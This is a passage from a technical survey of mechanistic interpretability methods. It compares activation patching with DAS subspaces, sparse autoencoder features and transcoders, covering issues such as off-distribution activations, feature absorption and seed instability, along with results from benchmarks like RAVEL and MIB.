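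They recommend patching the residual stream because every component's output at a token position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces by their statistical independence, not their patching effect. The paper argues that this rules out the illusory split, whose two parts depend strongly on each other. But in the three-entry network, the independence criterion would also rule out separating h₃ from the rest, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal. The acceptable direction would be (1, 0, 1)/√2, along which all the natural activations lie. Patching along it gives (5, 0, 5), which is the source vector.

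### Patched states that never occur naturally

The other two successful patches in that network produce (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5), which don't occur for any x. The patch on h₃, which produces (1, 0, 5), still shows that x can reach the output through h₃, because the state is unnatural only in that h₁ doesn't match h₃, and the output ignores h₁. In (3, 2, 1), however, the whole effect comes from h₂ having a value it never takes naturally.

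Grant and colleagues call these two kinds of departure from natural activations harmless and pernicious divergence. Besides their proof about coordinate patches, they measured divergence for three methods: adding the average difference in activations between two classes of input, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns the subspace size. Each produced a set of activations that differed from the natural set by more than natural samples differed from each other. This doesn't invalidate those methods' results, because divergence can be harmless.

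A change v to an activation is harmless to a claim about a later computation ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every activation x under study. The simplest case is a v in the null space of the next weight matrix. Another case involves a variable that affects behaviour only through its sign. A patch may combine a natural value of that variable with an unusual value of another, but the behaviour stays the same if the sign does. Such a change might still matter to a claim about the steps inside ψ.

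Grant and colleagues illustrate a pernicious case with a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three ReLU units is positive:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

| Activation h | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
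| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The model then classifies both B inputs as A, as intended. But the first input changes class only through u₃, which is zero on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

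A divergent state can also cause changes that a test misses. In an extension of the example, another part of the network supplies a context value. The network classifies the patched input as A when that value is below 0.75, but as a third class, C, when it is above. It never classifies natural inputs as C when the context value is between 0.75 and 1. An experimenter who tested the patch only with context values below 0.75 wouldn't see the switch to C.

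### Keeping patches close to natural activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each patched activation, they average natural activations in which the variables have the values that the patched one should represent. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, grows with the distance between the patched activation and this average, and falls as their directions become more similar.

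They tried the penalty with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small weight on the penalty, the patched activations moved closer to the natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy did not fall. They then applied a modified version, limited to the dimensions that represent the variables, to a small classifier trained on artificial data. Replacing the usual DAS loss with this version cut the divergence along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent with either loss. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes held out of training.

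The penalty reduces divergence of every kind, so it may reduce harmless differences while leaving a small but harmful one in place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can reveal when a patch succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but a patch to the residual stream could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and repeated the patch to determine which successes had depended on them.

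Distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor way to tell successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. Its accuracy here is the probability that a planted-pathway success was farther from natural activations than a genuine success, so guessing would give 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the probability was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the planted-pathway successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A penalty on distance at the patched site could therefore miss them.

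Checking what happens after the patch worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The probability was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

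DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models containing pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

These figures measure how readily DAS exploits a hidden pathway, not how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches depended on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions of variation and from the direction it had originally learned. About 30 per cent of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement at the final token then depended on such neurons. All these patches were in the residual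 stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems, so the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia may not apply to patches on MLP hidden activations.

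## What does a patch on sparse dictionary features change?

A patch on dictionary features moves the activation vector along the directions of the chosen features. The distance it moves along each direction depends on the feature values that a separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), computes for the two runs. An SAE learns thousands of directions from ordinary text, without the expected answers that DAS needs, so there is one less reason to distrust a successful patch. But the causal claim also depends on the dictionary, and two dictionaries of similar quality can support different claims.

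### Encoder, decoder and error

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list z of feature activations, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b + Dz

Each column dᵢ of the matrix D is the direction of one dictionary feature, usually scaled to length 1, and zᵢ is that feature's activation. The function σ sets most activations to zero and leaves none negative. The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ.

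Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · penalty(z)

The first term is the squared length of the error, and the second is a penalty that favours using few features. In early SAEs, σ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations and needs no penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2's residual stream. With k = 64, the reconstruction explained 89 per cent of the variance in the residual stream activations.

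### Keeping or dropping the error

A patch on dictionary features works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source input and encode the activation to get z_source.
2. Run it on the base input as far as the same place and encode the activation to get z_base.
3. Make a new list z′ by copying the chosen entries of z_source into z_base.
4. Decode only the change, and add it to the base activation: h′ = h_base + D(z′ − z_base).
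5. Let the model finish the base run from h′.

For a single feature, step 4 adds a multiple of dᵢ, as an ordinary direction patch does. The multiple is the difference between the feature's activations in the two runs, whereas an ordinary direction patch uses the difference between two dot products.

Another option is to decode the whole list and insert b + Dz′. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this also removes the reconstruction error, so the measured effect combines the edit with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. The edited activation in step 4 is b + Dz′ + e, which keeps the base run's reconstruction error e.

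Suppose a vector h has three entries, and the dictionary has one feature along the first entry, one along the second and none along the third. The encoder returns the first two entries exactly, and b is zero. The output is y = h₁ + 2h₃. The base vector is (1, 1, 1) and the source vector is (3, 1, 1), so the error is (0, 0, 1) in both runs.

| | h | y | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
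| Source run | (3, 1, 1) | 5 | +2 |
| Feature 1 patched, error kept | (3, 1, 1) | 5 | +2 |
| Feature 1 patched, error dropped | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Feature 2 patched, error kept | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Feature 2 patched, error dropped | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | −2 |

Dropping the error makes feature 1 look irrelevant, although it accounts for the whole difference between the runs, and makes feature 2 look important, although its activation is the same in both. Inserting the reconstruction with no edit also changes y by −2, so we could subtract that amount from each result. This correction is exact only if the later computation is linear. Otherwise, dropping the error can change how the network responds to the edit.

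The damage varies with the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced a residual stream vector in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction. With 768 features, this caused 8.5 per cent of the increase in loss that zeroing the vector would cause. With 49,152 features, it caused 2.2 per cent, which may still be more than the effect of a single feature.

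A feature patch that keeps the base error cannot transfer information held in the source error. Even patching every feature gives the source reconstruction plus the base error, rather than the source vector. Comparing this patch with a patch on the whole vector shows how much of the effect the dictionary misses.

### How a dictionary differs from a rotation

A rotated basis has as many directions as the space has dimensions, so each vector has exactly one list of coordinates. A dictionary usually has many more directions. Take three features in two dimensions:

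d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8)

The vector (0, 1.6) equals both d₂ + d₃ and 1.2d₁ + 2d₃, so which features are active depends on the encoder.

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and keeps only the largest. Let the base vector be (2, 0), or 2d₁, and the source vector (1.8, 2.4), or 3d₂. The encoder returns (2, 0, 0) for the base and (0, 3, 0) for the source, and both reconstructions are exact.

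Patching SAE feature 1 reduces its activation from 2 to 0 and gives the vector (0, 0). An ordinary direction patch along d₁ gives (1.8, 0), because leakage from feature 2 gives the source vector a component of 1.8 along d₁. If the dictionary matches the network's own features, the SAE patch is correct. Unlike a fixed reading direction, a nonlinear encoder can sometimes avoid leakage even when there are more features than dimensions, if few are active at once. This is the main theoretical advantage of a dictionary over a rotation.

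Because of the same nonlinearity, many features have zero activation in one or both runs. The patch adds a feature that is active only in the source run and removes one that is active only in the base run. If a feature is inactive in both, the patch does nothing, even if the two vectors differ along that feature's direction.

Encoding a patched vector again may not return the values we set. Patching feature 2 in the example sets the list to (2, 3, 0) and gives the vector (3.8, 2.4). The dot products are now 3.8, 4.2 and −0.36, so the encoder returns (0, 4.2, 0). We added feature 2 and left feature 1 alone, but in the encoder's output feature 1 is zero and feature 2 is stronger than in the source run. Similarly, if 64 features are active in a base run and a patch adds another, a TopK encoder with k = 64 can't return all 65.

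This mismatch weakens the claim that only one feature changed, which is true of the list but may not be true of the vector. A researcher can encode the patched vector again and report which other features changed. The mismatch doesn't make the patch invalid, because the language model never runs the encoder.

### An early patching experiment

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that features are good units to patch in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used the indirect-object task and made the source sentence by replacing the correct name with another, such as "Bob" with "Vanessa". They patched features in the residual stream at every token position, keeping the base run's error. They then measured how far the model's predictions remained from the source run's using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions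 are identical.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compares patching dictionary features with patching principal components. For each set of directions, a search algorithm ranked the units by how much patching them reduced the divergence from the target output on 50 examples. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, reaching a given divergence took fewer dictionary features than principal components, and a smaller total change to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

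However, the patching comparison didn't include neurons, residual coordinates or directions learned by DAS. The small number of patches is also partly a result of training the SAE to use few features on each input. Because of this training, the difference between two similar inputs will often involve only a few features, whether or not the model computes with them. In the experiment, dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty also reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the lowest divergence they could reach was higher.

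### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call it splitting when one concept corresponds to several dictionary features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Patching only one of them would test only part of the concept "starts with L", but a researcher who has found both can easily patch both.

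Absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to track a general concept but stays inactive on some examples, where a more specific feature also carries that concept. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a separate "short" feature was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the general feature's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount.

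They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time, keeping the reconstruction error. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information stored in the "short" feature.

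The sparsity penalty causes this. If every "short" also starts with "s", the SAE can represent both facts with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged the pair as described above.

Suppose p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for the word "short". Leaving aside the scaling to unit length, the SAE learns one feature with direction p, which is inactive on "short", and another with direction p + c:

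| Token | Activation vector | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | p | 1 | 0 |
| short | p + c | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the base is "snake" and the source is "short", patching the first letter should change nothing, because both words start with "s". But patching the "starts with S" feature reduces its activation from 1 to 0 and removes the letter information. If the base is "dog" instead, the letter should change, but the feature is inactive in both runs, so the patch does nothing. Patching the "short" feature does transfer the letter, but also the rest of the word's representation.

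Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible way to reduce it, Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on their own. On the first-letter test in Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

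### Dictionary size and training objective

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique and complete, with features that can't be divided further. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 (43 per cent) had no match in the 768-feature SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they weren't just finer versions of features it already had. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest match in the smaller one had a similarity of only about 0.3. A patching study using the smaller dictionary could miss the role of such a phrase, because part of its representation would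 be in the reconstruction error.

Features in the larger dictionaries could also be partly broken down. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 components, on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. It represented the feature for Albert Einstein as a combination of components for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the components explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of each feature was not broken down.

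A dictionary's size can affect which features it learns. For a set of coloured shapes, a small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because it can then describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two.

These dictionaries allow different patches. Suppose the base input is a blue square, the source input is a red circle, and we want to transfer only the colour. With the small dictionary, we patch the "blue" and "red" features and get a red square. With the large one, the only features that differ between the runs are "blue square" and "red circle". Patching both gives a red circle, and patching either alone removes or adds a colour and a shape together. No choice of features transfers the colour alone between these two runs, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

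The features an SAE learns also depend on its training objective. Ordinary SAE training minimises squared error, so it favours directions along which activations vary a lot, even if they hardly affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around one such direction. Replacing the activation's value along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. A version trained partly to preserve the model's output used only two features for the cluster.

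### Different seeds give different features

A different random seed gives a different dictionary, even with the same size, data and objective. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

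Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 per cent of them. Two trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a different meaning.

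Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement, but they used a more lenient test that compared only the decoder directions. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

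They also tested how much the two groups matter by removing features of each kind from the reconstruction and inserting the result into the model. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still increased the model's loss much less than removing the stable ones. Seed dependence may therefore affect patching results less than the number of unmatched features suggests, at least for features with large effects.

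As a group, the unstable features covered similar parts of the activation space in different SAEs, which suggests that each SAE had divided a shared subspace differently. That would favour patching the shared subspace as a unit, as DAS does. But the unstable features spanned an effective 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions, so patching their whole subspace would transfer a lot of other information too.

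The choice of σ also affects stability. In both studies, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at about the same sparsity, 81 per cent of the ReLU SAE's features were stable, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE. A stable feature can still be incomplete, since absorption is so widespread that a feature can reappear across seeds with the same kind of gap each time.

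Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the usual assumptions behind a causal claim about an SAE feature: that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, that each feature is indivisible and stands for one concept, and that the dictionary omits nothing causally relevant. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating its assumptions. Repeating a patch with dictionaries of other sizes and seeds would at least show whether the conclusion depends on a particular dictionary.

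### Well-matched features that never activate

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether it contains a direction close to a known one. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether dictionary features that meet this criterion also become active when the true feature is present. Bal trained a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. Because the true directions were known, Bal could find the dictionary feature closest to each one and check when it was active.

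In the audit, a dictionary feature is causally inert if it never activates in this test, so setting it to zero has no effect. In the table, a true feature counts as recovered if its closest match had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. For a published SAE on GPT-2 small, where the true directions are unknown, Bal estimated them from example prompts and lowered the threshold to 0.5.

| Dictionary | Recovered | Causally inert among these |
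|---|---|---|
| Small network, well-trained SAE | 22 of 22 features | 2 |
| Small network, degraded SAE | 18 of 22 features | 3 |
| GPT-2 small, published SAE | 7 of 83 concepts | 1 |

The abstract gives a much higher figure for the degraded SAE, with up to 77 per cent of recovered features inert. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest matches never activated, but only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. The rates in the table are better estimates, although they're based on very few features.

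The inert features in the well-trained SAE matched dictionary features almost perfectly, with similarities above 0.999. Bal traced them to pairs of true features that the network stored in opposite directions. One dictionary feature was the closest match for both features in a pair, but it responded to only one of them because activations can't be negative. An ordinary patch on this dictionary feature transfers nothing for the other true feature, because the dictionary feature's activation is zero whether or not that true feature is present.

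A researcher can still set the activation to a negative value by hand. In one case, this changed the output for the missing feature 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The direction was therefore useful for changing the network's behaviour, even though the dictionary feature couldn't detect the concept. For the same reason, a feature can work well for steering a model but fail in a patch between two natural runs.

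Bal checked only the closest direction, so the audit doesn't show that the SAE had lost the missing concepts. Another feature in the 128-feature dictionary may have responded to them. The result shows that high similarity isn't enough to choose a feature for patching. Checking first that the feature is active on examples of the concept takes very little effort.

### Transcoders

SAE features describe an activation at one place in the model. To explain how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one, a researcher also has to account for the MLPs in between, whose nonlinearities make the effect depend on everything else in the input. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, dealt with this in a small model of the board game Othello by treating each neuron as if it stayed on or off. The contributions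 of earlier features then add up, so no patching is needed.

A contribution calculated in this way can differ from the effect of an intervention. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from feature A and −2 from everything else, so its output is 1. With the neuron fixed as "on", feature A contributes 3. But if we remove feature A, the neuron's input falls to −2, so its output falls by only 1, from 1 to 0.

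A transcoder simplifies the problem by replacing the MLP itself. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

TC(h) = c + D ReLU(Uh + b)

The rows uⱼ of U determine when each feature becomes active, and the columns dᵢ of D are what the features add to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to the input of feature j in a later layer is

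zᵢ(dᵢ·uⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. If dᵢ·uⱼ is 0.5 and zᵢ is 2, feature i contributes 1 to feature j's input before the ReLU. As Shi and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that feature i makes feature j active, because feature j's activation also depends on other contributions and its threshold.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one, which avoids learning the same feature again at each layer. Researchers use these features to build a replacement model for a single prompt, keeping the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values and adding an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. They can then draw a graph of how features contribute to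 each other and to the output.

The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Even a very bad transcoder would match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. It is also uncertain how well ordinary transcoders perform. Shi and colleagues cite one study in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three small models, and another in which transcoders did worse than SAEs at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

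The graph is therefore a set of predictions to test in the original model. If it shows that feature i increases feature j, we can subtract zᵢdᵢ from the original MLP's output, run the rest of the model normally, and check whether feature j and the final output change as predicted. Attention and normalisation can respond in this test, unlike in the replacement model, so a failed prediction may be due to their response rather than an error in the transcoder. We can distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with attention and normalisation fixed at their original values.

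Cross-layer features are harder to test because each one contributes to several layers. If we edit all its contributions at once, the original MLPs in later layers also respond to the earliest edit, so we may count part of the effect twice. Editing only the earliest contribution is a stricter test of whether the original model computes what the graph shows, because the later MLPs then have to produce the rest of the effect themselves.

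## Which units best isolate a known variable?

The subspaces that DAS learns isolate known variables better than other units in nearly all published comparisons. Sets of residual coordinates usually come second, and SAE features have rarely done better than coordinates. However, a patch that separates nothing can still get half the maximum score or more, so the scores need careful reading.

### Changing one answer and keeping another

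Most of these comparisons use or adapt a test from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which measures whether a method can separate facts about the same thing, such as a city's country and its continent. Suppose the base city is Toronto and the source city is Tokyo. Patching the units for "country" at the city's token should make the model complete "Toronto is a city in the country of" with "Japan". When the prompt is about Toronto's continent instead, the patched model should still output "North America".

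The cause score is the share of patches that change the targeted answer as intended. The isolation score is the share that leave the other answer unchanged, and the disentangle score is the average of the two. Copying the whole vector scores high on cause and low on isolation, while copying nothing does the reverse, so both get a disentangle score of about 50 out of 100 if the two cities never share an answer. A score near 50 can therefore come from patches that do almost nothing. When Sun and colleagues tested one version of HyperDAS on Nobel laureates, it changed the targeted fact in 2 per cent of cases and left other facts alone in 99 per cent, which averages to about 50.

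To choose among coordinates, principal components or dictionary features, researchers train a mask. Each unit i gets a trainable number mᵢ, and its patched value is

new fᵢ = (1 − gᵢ)fᵢ,base + gᵢfᵢ,source

gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−mᵢ/T))

The weight gᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Lowering T during training pushes it towards 0 or 1, so the patch eventually either copies a unit or leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as DAS. Mask training therefore uses the expected answers to choose among fixed units, whereas DAS uses them to construct the units.

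Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Llama-2-7B. Both masks and DAS improved when trained to change one fact while keeping the others, and DAS trained this way did best.

### A city's country and continent in GPT-2 small

An early test of SAE features came from Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used 40 single-token cities whose country and continent the model knew, and patched the residual stream at the city's token. The units were residual coordinates (which they call "neurons"), directions from DAS, and features from four public SAEs. These are the results at layer 1, in per cent:

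| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Disentangle, country patch | Disentangle, continent patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Residual coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 | 57 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 | 52 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 45 |

The score of 71 for coordinates doesn't measure the effect of patching single coordinates. The country mask selected 89 per cent of them at layer 1 and 88 per cent at layer 5, while the continent mask selected about 12 per cent. The loss didn't penalise mask size, so the patch may not have needed all the coordinates selected. DAS also used large subspaces, with 76 per cent of its directions for country and 21 per cent for continent.

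It is doubtful that the coordinate masks separated the two variables at all. Chaudhary and Geiger generated 1,600 patches for each variable, which is the number of ordered pairs among 40 cities, so many pairs presumably share a continent. If 47 per cent do, copying the entire vector would change the country every time and keep the continent 47 per cent of the time, for a disentangle score of about 73. Copying nothing would score the same in the continent test. The masks were close to these trivial solutions. They copied most of the vector for country and little of it for continent, and scored 71 and 72. The OpenAI SAE's 73 may have the same explanation, and only the DAS scores clearly require some separation.

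*PLOT* (2026) avoids this problem by separately testing pairs in which the source changes the variable and pairs in which it doesn't. A method that finds nothing can score perfectly on the second set but not on the first.

The differences between the SAEs partly reflect damage from reconstruction, because Chaudhary and Geiger inserted the decoded features without the reconstruction error. Before any patch, the model still got 95 per cent of the answers right with the OpenAI SAE, but only 56 per cent with the Bloom SAE and 1 per cent with the second Apollo SAE. This last figure is hard to reconcile with the second Apollo SAE's 86 per cent success at changing the country. At layer 5 the Bloom SAE did much better, with a disentangle score of 64 for the country patch, compared with 70 for the OpenAI SAE, 73 for coordinates and 94 for DAS.

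The experiment was small, and Chaudhary and Geiger split the data by patch rather than by city, so the same cities could appear in both training and testing. A high score therefore doesn't show that a subspace works for new cities. This matters most for DAS, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, compared with 768 for a coordinate mask.

### MIB's causal-variable track

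Mueller and colleagues made a much broader comparison in MIB, with five tasks and larger models. Two of the tasks use multiple-choice questions, for which they hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its label. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example of how a patch can tell these variables apart. The base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right. The source question has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. Patching the position from the source question should make the model answer "A", the fourth label in the base question, while patching the label should make it answer "D".

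For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues patched the residual stream at a few candidate tokens in each layer and kept the best token. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and the last three are for the city test.

| Units | Answer | Position | Carry in addition | Continent | Country | Language |
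|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Masked coordinates | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

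The order was similar in the other models. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, DAS averaged higher than masked coordinates in 17 of 18 comparisons. SAE features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than coordinates in all 16 comparisons that included them. At the best layer, SAE features sometimes did as well as coordinates or better. On the city test in Gemma-2, they were one point ahead for both continent and language.

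The position variable gives the clearest evidence for learned directions. DAS scored 76 on it with only 16 dimensions, while a mask that could select any number of coordinates scored 63. Principal components also form a rotated basis, but they are chosen without using the expected answers, and they scored 64. Rotation alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of DAS.

For the answer variable, the best-layer scores are much less informative than the averages. Copying the whole vector at the last token of the last layer must transfer the answer, so it is guaranteed to score 100. A mask can get close to this by selecting nearly everything. DAS couldn't, because Mueller and colleagues limited it to half the dimensions of the residual stream, which may be why it reached only 94 while coordinates reached 99. At most other layers, the whole vector carries both the position and the answer, and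 DAS was better at separating them.

On the city test, half of the prompts ask about the patched fact and half ask about another one, so the natural baseline is about 50 rather than 0. DAS scored an average of 57 for country across layers, only 8 points above copying the whole vector.

Mueller and colleagues judge every method's results on the carry variable in Gemma-2 to be at chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 54 for DAS, 47 for coordinates, 38 for SAE features and 35 for the whole vector. Llama represents a two-digit number as one token and Gemma doesn't, which may explain the difference. These models may also have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures, so a tie at chance isn't evidence that the units are equally good.

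The indirect-object task uses attention-head outputs in GPT-2 small and is scored by the squared error in the predicted logit difference, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS had an error of 2.20, coordinates 2.22, principal components 2.24 and whole heads 2.45. For the name itself, the errors were 2.08, 2.35, 2.33 and 2.82, in the same order. Learned directions helped with the name but made almost no difference for its position. Mueller and colleagues didn't report SAE features on this task.

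### Later methods

Variants of DAS have since outperformed it on some of these tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two variants that one team trained with added nonlinear functions. On the city test in Llama-3.1, the higher of the two variants' scores was 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for ordinary DAS. On the carry variable, the team submitted only one variant, which scored 53, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

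One variant uses its nonlinear network only during training. If the final patch is an ordinary linear one, the variant's gains mean that DAS's usual training missed better subspaces, so the original DAS scores were not an upper limit. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive enough mapping could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.

HyperDAS also beat DAS on the original RAVEL data. In Llama-3-8B, it averaged a disentangle score of 84.7 over five kinds of entity, compared with 76.0 for DAS trained on both requirements. For cities, it raised the cause score from 56 to 71 and the isolation score from 78 to 94. Part of this advantage may come from HyperDAS choosing the token positions as well as the subspace, since DAS patched a fixed token.

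Muratore and Mathis reduced the supervision needed to learn a subspace. Their method uses a list of possible answers and a rule for how a patch should change them, and it takes the expected answers from the model's own outputs. It performed about as well as DAS on MIB with the same amount of data and training, so learning a good subspace doesn't require correct answers from outside the model, though it still requires training on the effects of patches.

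### SAEBench's version of the city test

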